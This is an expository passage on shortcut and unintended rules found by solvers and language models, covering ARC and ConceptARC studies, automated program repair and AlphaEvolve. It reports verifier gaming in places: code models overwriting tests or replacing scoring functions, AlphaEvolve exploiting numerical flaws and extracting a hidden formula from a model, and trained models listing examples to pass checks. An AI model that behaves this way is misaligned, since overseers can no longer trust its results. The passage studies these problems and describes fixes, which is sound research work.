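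*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, November 2026) describes an evolutionary solver for ARC puzzles that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate rules, keeping those whose grids come closest to the demonstrated ones. For 164 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in the original ARC, it found a program that reproduced every demonstration, but it solved only 110 of the 400, with two attempts allowed at each.

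The solver found programs that fitted every demonstration on 164 puzzles but solved only 110 puzzles in total, so on at least 54 a program that fitted every demonstration failed the test. Favole and colleagues warn that this difference is not a direct count of overfitting, because the solver sometimes passes the test with a program that fails a demonstration. Such cases can only make the difference too low. A longer search did not help much. Raising the time per puzzle from 14 minutes to 64 increased the number of fitted puzzles from 146 to 164 and the number solved only from 103 to 110.

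In one of the failures, the program extends lines from isolated pixels towards other objects until something blocks them, which reproduces all four demonstrations. None of the demonstrations has additional pixels in the path of these lines, but the test grid does, so there the program makes connections that the designer did not intend.

Shorter programs did better. On the training puzzles, with the results of three runs added together, the share of fitted puzzles that the solver also solved fell steadily with the number of rules in the program:

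| Rules in the program | Puzzles fitted | Share of these also solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single operation on the whole grid) | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

This doesn't prove that extra rules cause the failures, since harder puzzles may need longer programs, as Favole and colleagues acknowledge. In the final ranking of programs that fit, their solver also runs a check before it considers length. It finds colours that appear in the input of only one demonstration, deletes the rules that mention them, and penalises the program if it no longer fits. A program that treats each demonstration as a special case is likely to fail this check, however short it is.

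Choosing the shortest rule that fits the examples gives the wrong answer whenever the intended rule is longer. This probably happens with the string "wor". In the language that Wang and colleagues used, a fixed position in a string takes one number, while a position defined by the surrounding text takes two patterns and two numbers. Choosing the shortest program would therefore give "the first three characters".

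People also seem to err toward shorter rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program and kept the result if it produced exactly the wrong grid the person had drawn. This worked for about half of the wrong attempts they considered. On the training puzzles, the reconstructed programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The procedure itself tends to shorten programs, but when they used it to reproduce right answers, it shortened them by only 5%.

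### The size principle

Simplicity is not the only thing that people go by. Suppose someone has in mind a set of numbers up to 100 and gives four members of it: 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Powers of two" seems a much better guess than "even numbers", although both fit and "even numbers" is hardly the more complicated idea. Cognitive scientists explain this with the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the intended set, with repeats allowed, then the probability of drawing any particular n examples is

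P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ

where size is the number of cases that the rule covers. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers up to 100. The four examples therefore have a probability of (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, under the first rule and (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000, under the second. That favours powers of two by about 4,800 to 1. After the first example alone, the advantage was only about 8 to 1. In other words, it would be a remarkable coincidence if four random even numbers all turned out to be powers of two.

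On its own, though, the size principle favours a bare list of the examples. The list 2, 8, 16, 64 has four members and "powers of two" has six, so the examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as probable under the list. A preference for simple rules has to correct this. If the list starts out a thousand times less probable than "powers of two", then "powers of two" ends up about 200 times as probable as the list. The preference for simplicity stops the system from memorising the examples, while the size principle keeps it from choosing a simple rule that is much too broad.

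The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone picks numbers between 1 and 100 without regard to the rule and then labels each one as in or out. Every rule that fits the labels then predicts them with certainty, so a rule's size makes no difference. The Bongard solver treats its images this way. Using the size principle in such cases can make a shortcut look certain. If a designer who meant "even numbers" had chosen 2, 8, 16 and 64 carelessly, a learner who assumed they were drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule would be almost sure of the wrong rule.

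### Examples chosen by a teacher

Careful designers choose their examples deliberately, and a few well-chosen ones can replace many random ones. Take the rule "at least 38" for whole numbers from 1 to 100. There are a hundred rules of the form "at least t", so by the sample bound, it takes about 150 random examples to get within 5% of the right rule with 95% confidence. A teacher needs only two examples, one showing that 37 doesn't fit the rule and one showing that 38 does.

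Padhi and colleagues' theorem already allows for well-chosen examples, because they count a problem as learnable from m examples if at least one set of m examples leads the learner to a solution. Even the best set can therefore fail if the grammar is rich enough. But by the same theorem, some other learner could solve the same problem from m examples, so whether a set of examples is good depends on the learner's preferences.

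Cross-validation is also unreliable when a teacher chooses the examples, even if it holds back only one at a time. Suppose the teacher of "at least 38" gives four examples: 10 and 37 are out, while 38 and 90 are in. A learner that puts its cut-off midway between the highest "out" and the lowest "in" gets the rule right from all four. Without 37, however, it puts the cut-off at 24 and wrongly accepts 37. Without 38, it puts the cut-off at 63.5 and wrongly rejects 38. It gets only 10 and 90 right, so its cross-validation score is 50%, no better than chance. The most informative examples are the ones that nobody can predict from the rest, which is why the method was of little use on Bongard's drawings.

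Cross-validation can also pass an unintended rule. If the string task had come with five examples, each with exactly three letters before the first capital, the rule "the first three characters" would have passed on every held-out example.

A learner can infer more from the examples by considering why the teacher chose them. Suppose the rule is either "even numbers" or "powers of two", both equally likely, and the teacher can show either 8 or 10. A learner who ignores the teacher's reasons gives each rule a probability of 1/2 after seeing 8, and is certain of "even numbers" after seeing 10. Now suppose the teacher chooses each example in proportion to the probability that learner would give the intended rule after seeing it. A teacher who means "even numbers" shows 10 twice as often as 8, so 8 comes up a third of the time. A teacher who means "powers of two" has to show 8. A learner who knows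 how the teacher chooses and sees 8 can put the probability of "powers of two" at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%.

The same reasoning favours the intended rule in the string task, which is "everything before the first capital". A teacher who meant this rule could not have ruled out a length rule with one example, because the output always has some length. If the teacher had meant "the first three characters", they could easily have chosen a string whose first capital was not in fourth place. But the strings in that task are arbitrary, and if no teacher selected them, the conclusion is right but the argument for it fails.

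A learner who reasons about a teacher also assumes that the teacher foresaw the rules the learner is considering. ARC's designers seem to have foreseen people's rules fairly well. Among the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct, about 21% matched a rule that fitted only some of the demonstrations, and only 1.7% matched a rule that fitted all of them. These figures leave out anyone who reached the right answer with an unintended rule. But the designers were choosing coloured grids for solvers who see colours, so they had no reason to exclude a rule about the second smallest colour code, which is unlikely to occur to a person looking at the grid.

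## What rules do language models use when they solve grid puzzles?

The rule about the second smallest colour code is one of several that language models have proposed but the puzzle designers did not intend. Beger and colleagues measured how often this happens on ConceptARC.

### A rule with every answer

ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below", "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480. The human data came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles in colour, drew their answers in a grid editor and wrote down the rule they had used.

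The three models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the puzzles either as text or as images. They had one attempt at each test grid and had to return a rule in words and a grid of digits. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. A grid counted as right only if every cell was correct and the model used the requested format. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort:

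| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

When o3 worked from text, it scored slightly higher than people, who scored 73%. The strict format mattered most for Claude. Accepting grids with stray brackets or commas would have raised its score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

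The researchers then sorted the rules by hand, comparing them with the designers' statements of the intended rules. A "correct-intended" rule matches the intended one. A "correct-unintended" rule is a shortcut, because it fits all the demonstrations but relies on something other than the intended rule. An "incorrect" rule fails on at least one demonstration. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreement.

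To check how far the sorting depended on the person doing it, four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it averaged 0.70, which implies about 49% agreement by chance. Disagreement on 15% of the rules makes small differences between models doubtful but is less likely to explain a large gap between models and people.

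The researchers also checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it. In the text runs with Python, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of the cases they could judge for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. A match shows that the rule predicts the model's answer, but it doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce that answer.

### Right grids with other rules

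The next table shows which rules came with the right grids. The models worked from text with Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Shortcut rule | Rule that fails on a demonstration | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with a shortcut or an incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

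An incorrect rule can produce a correct grid. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an earlier poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, gives an example from the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects. In one run, o3 proposed deleting every coloured region that touches the edge of the grid. That rule fails on two of the demonstrations but happens to work on the test grid. If only shortcuts are counted, the relative gap between o3 (20.9%) and people (3.2%) is wider.

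Shortcuts were even more common among o3's wrong answers, where they made up 52%. Converting the percentages into counts shows that o3 stated the intended rule for 275 test grids and got 264 (96%) of them right. It stated a shortcut for 137 and got 76 (55%) right. The corresponding rates were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Many shortcuts therefore fail on ConceptARC's test grids, and the accuracy scores already reflect this. But o3's score doesn't show that a shortcut gave the right answer on 76 test grids, 16% of the total.

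Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium helped it find the intended rules mainly when it could use Python. Without Python, the number of intended rules rose only from 257 to 262, while shortcuts rose from 99 to 136. Incorrect rules became less common, so the extra effort mostly helped o3 find rules that fitted the demonstrations, whether or not they were intended. With Python, intended rules rose from 230 to 275 and shortcuts only from 133 to 137.

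Differences like these may be partly noise. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the overall rates hardly changed, but the models gave the same type of rule all three times on only about 55% of the grids. A model that uses a shortcut on one attempt may find the intended rule on the next.

### Kinds of shortcut

Many of the shortcuts rely on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", the intended rule depends on which colour is out of place. o3's rule instead extended the colour with the largest digit upwards over the other colour. This worked because the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger digit in both demonstrations. If the two colours swapped digits, the rule would overwrite the wrong one.

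Other rules replace a concept such as "inside" with a check on neighbouring cells. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that extends to the edge of the grid. This usually finds the magenta cells outside a shape. But if there is a solid three-by-three magenta block outside the shape, its middle cell touches only magenta, so the rule would leave that cell magenta. In a puzzle that required removing noise, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours, without identifying the objects it was supposed to keep.

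Some rules are long algorithms with no apparent connection to the concept. In one puzzle, the solver must return a single copy of a repeated pattern. o3's rule removes the background cells from each row and finds the shortest sequence that repeats to form what is left. It then trims the rows to the length of the longest such sequence and does much the same vertically. This works on the demonstrations, but if the pattern were a solid two-by-two square, each row would contain only repetitions of one colour, and the rule would return a single cell. Beger and colleagues suspect that models produce such rules when simpler ones have failed.

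A rule can also rely on a measurement that only tends to accompany the concept. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the one at the bottom. It chose the shape with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A covered shape loses visible cells, so its density tends to be low. The rule works on all the demonstrations and all three test grids, but it would fail if a five-cell plus sign lay on top of a solid five-by-five square. The square would have 20 of its 25 cells visible, a density of 80%, while the plus sign would fill five cells of a three-by-three box, a density of 56%. Claude's rule would therefore choose the plus sign instead of the square.

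In a similar example from the poster, the solver must list colours from the outermost to the innermost. o3 instead listed them from the most to the least frequent. An outer ring usually has more cells than what it surrounds, but not always. A seven-by-seven frame one cell thick has 24 cells, and the solid square that fills it has 25.

Sometimes a model's rule is a separate case for each demonstration. In one shape-completion puzzle, a grey template shows what the finished shape should look like. o3 ignored the template and linked each finished shape to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration. Such a rule is close to the program that lists its examples, although it may describe each case accurately.

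Finally, a puzzle may allow so few plausible answers that a wrong rule often succeeds. In one puzzle, the answer always seems to include a cyan line at the top or on the right, depending on the orientation of the coloured parts. o3 based its choice on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Any rule that ignores the concept when choosing between two options will be right about half the time, and has a one in eight chance of passing all three test grids.

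These kinds overlap. Shortcuts were also far more common for some concepts than for others. In the text runs, shortcuts made up 30% on average of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations, but 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of another and 52% for puzzles about removing noise.

People and models also worded their rules differently. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models more often used words for parts of the grid, such as "cell", "row" and "value". People's shortcuts mentioned objects about as often as their other rules did, but the models' shortcuts mentioned them less often. Beger and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they chose the words after reading the rules.

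### Images reverse the error

With images, the models had much lower scores, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. This table compares the two for the runs with Python, counting all 480 test grids:

| Model | Input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
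| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

A model might correctly conclude that it should remove the top and bottom objects, but return a grid with one row too few. Models also often put an object in slightly the wrong place or gave a colour the wrong digit. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of the image answers they could judge for o3, 60% for Claude and 77% for Gemini. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing libraries to read the grid.

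Accuracy therefore overstates how often the models find the intended rule when they work from text, and understates it when they work from images. Claude's text run is an exception. Claude produced 52 right grids without stating the intended rule, and 64 wrong grids despite stating it. These two kinds of mismatch nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy was close to the rate at which it stated the intended rule, even though the two measures differed on about a quarter of the test grids.

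### Is the comparison with people fair?

Nobody has tested how many shortcuts people would take if they too saw digits, but the image runs provide some evidence about how digits affect the models. At medium effort and without Python, shortcuts made up 34% of o3's rules that fitted the demonstrations when it worked from text, and 16% when it worked from images. When o3 had both images and Python, which allowed it to turn a picture back into numbers, the share was 32%.

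This suggests that using numbers leads to more shortcuts, but there are other possible explanations. Without Python, o3 found a rule that fitted the demonstrations for only 174 puzzles shown as images, compared with 398 shown as text, and those 174 may have been the easier ones. Misreading an image can also lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut. Some further evidence that digits matter comes from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, which did worse on ARC puzzles when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols.

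The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that came with people's right answers, usually because the rule was missing or unclear. Leaving these out raises the human share of shortcut or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. Counting them all as shortcut or incorrect would raise it to 26%, almost the same as for o3. It is unlikely that they all were, since a person who writes nothing useful may still have seen the intended pattern, but the comparison with o3 depends on how they are counted.

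The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, which is a serious gap because o3's shortcuts were concentrated in its wrong answers. The best available evidence comes from LeGris and colleagues' work on ARC, where only 1.7% of the wrong answers they could reconstruct matched a rule that fitted every demonstration. This is far below o3's 52%, but the comparison is rough because that study used different puzzles and inferred the rules from people's grids.

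An unintended rule is not necessarily an error. Claude's density rule gives the right answer on every test grid for its puzzle, so nothing in ConceptARC counts against it. Unintended rules are still a worse guide to the designers' answers, since o3's shortcuts were right 55% of the time, compared with 96% for its intended rules. But these rates measure agreement with the designers' answer key, so they can't establish that the shortcuts are worse for every purpose.

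### What newer models can do with a rule

The three models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones score close to the maximum on the ARC tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, a score table from the foundation that runs these tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at 98.5% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified in December 2025 scored 37.6%. These scores count correct grids, regardless of the rule the model used to produce them.

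Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether five models that came out after o3 could use a rule in other ways. They did not sort the rules into intended and unintended. Instead, they took the 400 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and gave each model five further tasks per puzzle, each in a new conversation:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
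- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work out an input that would produce a given output.

Programs that implement the intended rule checked the answers. On one puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right test grid and then failed all five tasks. The overall results were as follows:

| Model | Right test grid | Right program | All five tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
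| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% |

Much of the large drop in the last column comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 33% of puzzles. Many failures also occurred even though the model had found the right rule. When a model had written a correct program but failed one of the other tasks, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so it usually had not followed the rule it had stated.

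The programs are better evidence about shortcuts, because each had to work on about 250 prepared pairs of grids and 50 new ones as well as the original puzzle. The share of puzzles for which the three proprietary models wrote a correct program was 10 to 21 percentage points lower than the share they solved in the usual way. Across all five models, 84% of the failed programs ran but returned at least one wrong grid. Presumably some were shortcuts and others would have failed on the demonstrations too, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell did not separate the two.

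The result also depends heavily on which new grids count as fair tests. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of the grey cell in a row determines the row's colour. One set of programs for generating test grids extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, which a solver has no reason to expect. On grids from this broader set, the models' success rate fell to about 3%. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore used a different set that stays close to the demonstrations.

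The models may have seen the public ARC puzzles in training, so the researchers also made 50 new ones. On the new puzzles, the models produced the correct test grid 17% to 64% of the time and a correct program only 6% to 25% of the time. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since released stronger models.

More test grids per puzzle also make it harder for a shortcut to pass. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that used ConceptARC's 16 concepts to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights are public, solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

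Not every failure implies a wrong rule. A model that knew the rule but had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time. Ambiguous puzzles are a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids on 69% of them.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so for 58%, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. The test grids were the same in both cases, so the network trained on three demonstrations had evidently learned partial rules or shortcuts that the additional demonstrations ruled out. A language model starts with far more knowledge, so it may not need as many demonstrations.

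The new puzzles also make it less clear what a high score on one concept means. On the original ConceptARC, o3 scored 80% on counting, while people scored 61%. Most of those counting puzzles require only a small output, such as a bar whose length gives the count. In the new set, the solver must draw the count as coloured stripes over the input grid. Counting was the hardest concept there for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 33% on it and 36% on the closely related "same and different". The two sets were tested on different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but scores seem to depend on the format of the answer as well as the ability to count.

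### A level won with the wrong theory

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, so a player who wins one level for the wrong reason may fail the next.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, describes how this happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation's staff wrote down the correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% overall, and Opus scored 0.18%.

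In a game called ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions. Its theory that clicking teleported the active character was wrong, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus's new theory was that clicking each target would fill it, and it never recovered. From its score on the first level alone, Opus would have appeared to understand the game.

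ARC Prize describes a second game, ar25, as the same pattern, but it seems to be a different problem because Opus's first theory was incomplete rather than wrong. On the first level, Opus correctly worked out that movements were mirrored. On the second, it discovered that it could move the axis of the mirror, but then started inventing rules about punching holes. The analysis doesn't count how many levels the models won with a wrong theory, so ka59 shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

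Some of the trouble may have come from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. Losing its reasoning between moves makes it harder for a model to correct a theory, although this doesn't explain why Opus misread the click.

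Scores have since risen sharply. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With an adapted set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November with the adapted set-up.

In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In the standard set-up, it wrote compact notes on each game, listing coordinates, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. Such results are better evidence that a model has found the intended rule than a single correct grid is, because a misunderstanding like the one in ka59 would probably make the player fail a later level. But a level tests only the parts of a player's theory that are needed to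 win that level. If no level in ka59 had required pushing, Opus could have finished the game still believing that a click teleports the character.

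## Do automatic checkers reward shortcut rules?

Every automatic checker, or verifier, leaves something untested, just as a game level leaves part of a player's theory untested. This matters more when the verifier's score decides which program a search keeps, or which of a model's answers training makes more likely. The system then comes to satisfy whatever the verifier checks, whether or not the designer wanted that.

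An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a search tries 10,001 changes to a faulty program, only one of which is right, and the tests catch 99% of the wrong ones. About 100 wrong changes pass along with the right one, so a change that passes has roughly a 1% chance of being right. If a programmer who has studied the fault instead writes three candidate repairs, one of them right, a repair that passes the same tests has about a 98% chance of being right.

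### Repairs that pass the tests

Automated program repair provided an early example in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from three systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Each system starts with a set of tests, at least one of which exposes the fault. It then changes the program in many ways and keeps any version that passes. The paper calls a patch "plausible" if the patched program gives the right output on every test, and "correct" if the patch removes the fault.

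Earlier papers had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 faults. Few of these repairs survived the new analysis, which also covered Kali, a system that Qi and colleagues built for comparison:

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults considered | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Repairs reported earlier | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Faults with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
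| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Many of the reported repairs were not even plausible, because some of the tests checked only for exit code 0, the signal that a program has finished normally, and not for the right output. The plausible patches did produce the right outputs on the tests, but most of them removed something that the tests hardly covered. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or making the program leave it early. For example, suppose a photo program crashes when it makes a thumbnail of a very large image. Deleting the thumbnail code stops the crash, and if no test checks that thumbnails are made, the patch passes. Some of the real deletions removed important checks and created new security holes.

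Kali can do little except remove functionality, yet on these faults it found at least as many plausible and correct patches as the other systems, which use more elaborate searches.

Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches. A better verifier can reject wrong answers, but the search still has to find a right one. SPR, a later system, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, but GenProg could express only three of these. GenProg's score also gave its search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so a nearly correct patch usually scored no higher than the original program. The low counts were also partly due to the benchmark, since 36 of the 105 "faults" were deliberate changes to what a program does.

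One way to measure this kind of overfitting is to hold back some of the tests. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019) describes a study by Smith and colleagues that did this with 998 faults. GenProg and RSRepair used one set of tests to build their patches, and the researchers used a second set to judge them. The second set can expose a patch that fits only the first, but a patch that deletes the thumbnail code passes both if neither set tests thumbnails.

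Language models that write code can also tamper with the verifier. Helff and colleagues cite 2025 reports of models that overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early to get a pass. Preventing a model from editing the test files would stop some of this, but not a patch that deletes untested code, because that patch doesn't change the tests.

### Conditions checked at a few points

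A verifier can also have gaps in its arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects such as tight packings of shapes. A language model rewrites programs, and a verifier runs each program and scores the object it produces. The best-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But in some runs the researchers saw a program score well by exploiting a flaw in the set-up, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

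One of the flaws they name is a verifier that replaces a condition on every point with a check at separate points. Suppose that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and that the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.5

At all eleven points the cosine is 1, so f equals 0.5 and passes. Halfway between them f falls to −1.5, and it is negative on two-thirds of the interval. A verifier that used these points to estimate the average of f would also be wrong, because it would get 0.5 when the true average is −0.5.

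A finer grid is not enough, since cos(40πx) − 0.5 passes a check at every multiple of 0.05. A limit on the function's steepness solves the problem. If f never rises or falls faster than 5 units per unit of x, and equals 0.5 at all eleven points, it cannot go below 0.25 anywhere, because no point is more than 0.05 from a checked one and 0.5 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

AlphaEvolve exploited errors in numerical integration on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which involved integrals of a function multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. When allowed to propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one whose approximate integrals gave it an impossibly high score. The researchers write that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which had worked well on similar problems.

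In another exploit, AlphaEvolve took advantage of the straight lines a verifier drew between points. The task was to find the smallest share of triangles a network can have for each share of possible connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, and the verifier plotted each as a point, with the share of connections on the horizontal axis and the share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving smaller areas better scores. But the true minimum curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the measured area smaller than the area under the true curve.

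The fix resembles the limit on steepness. The minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of connections grows, and it rises at most three times as fast. So the new verifier drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. That area cannot be smaller than the true area. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve converged on the right solution.

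In both cases, the scores exceeded a limit that mathematicians had already proved, so the researchers could tell that something was wrong. Without such a limit, researchers could mistake a small false improvement for a discovery until someone checked the object itself.

Georgiev and colleagues also took precautions on other problems. When the task was to make infinite cylinders touch one another, they counted only contacts inside a fixed cube, because rounding errors could make nearly parallel cylinders falsely count as touching. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions.

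AlphaEvolve also found an exploit that didn't involve arithmetic, in a game where its programs had to guess hidden functions. The programs could question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Some phrasings led the model to include the formula in its reply, for instance when explaining whether the function was periodic. Soon the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers then restricted the replies to yes or no, which seemed to work better, although the model often answered wrongly.

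### Cases shown and cases scored

A verifier also determines which cases a rule has to cover. One of AlphaEvolve's problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n-by-n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. For n = 36, a simple construction takes 70 tiles and the best takes 45. The prompt asked for a program that would work for every n, but the verifier scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these programs on all values of n, its results were inconsistent for values that weren't perfect squares.

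Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve saw fewer earlier solutions. On several problems, including the one about tiles, they showed it the best solutions only for small n. The finding is consistent with the evidence that extra examples rule out shortcuts, because the verifier still scored each program on large cases as well as small ones. A program therefore had to extend a pattern to sizes for which it had no solution to copy. The researchers give no figures for this effect, so it is best to treat it as practical advice.

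### Listing the trains

Unlike AlphaEvolve's search, which selects programs without changing the language model that writes them, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model itself. The model writes answers to a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLVR has become a standard way to train models to reason.

Helff and colleagues studied this question using 1,000 train puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. In each puzzle, a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. The model is instructed to give a minimal rule that captures the underlying pattern in the trains' attributes. A list of the eastbound trains does not follow these instructions, but it passes an extensional check.

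Some models produced such lists openly. On one task, GPT-5 Mini wrote "eastbound(train0)", "eastbound(train1)" and so on up to train9. GPT-5's disguised lists, which name cars instead of trains, had this form:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); ...; has_car(T, car10_1)`

The semicolons mean "or". Each car belongs to one train, so naming the car is another way of naming the train.

Helff and colleagues devised isomorphic perturbation testing to detect both kinds of list. The test renames the trains and cars and checks the same rule again. Each task has facts B, eastbound trains E⁺ and westbound trains E⁻. As before, a rule H passes if, together with B, it implies "eastbound" for every train in E⁺ and for none in E⁻.

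A renaming Φ gives each train and car a different name but does not change attributes such as "red". Applying Φ to the facts and labels produces a second task, (Φ(B), Φ(E⁺), Φ(E⁻)), with the same logical structure. The rule H stays as the model wrote it. H is called a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one.

In the example with two trains, Φ turns train0 and car0 into t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 into t2 and c2:

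| | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has car0, which is red; train1 has car1, which is blue | t1 has c1, which is red; t2 has c2, which is blue |
| The rule must cover | train0 only | t1 only |
| "A train with a red car is eastbound" | Passes | Passes |
| "train0 is eastbound" | Passes | Fails, because it implies nothing about t1 |
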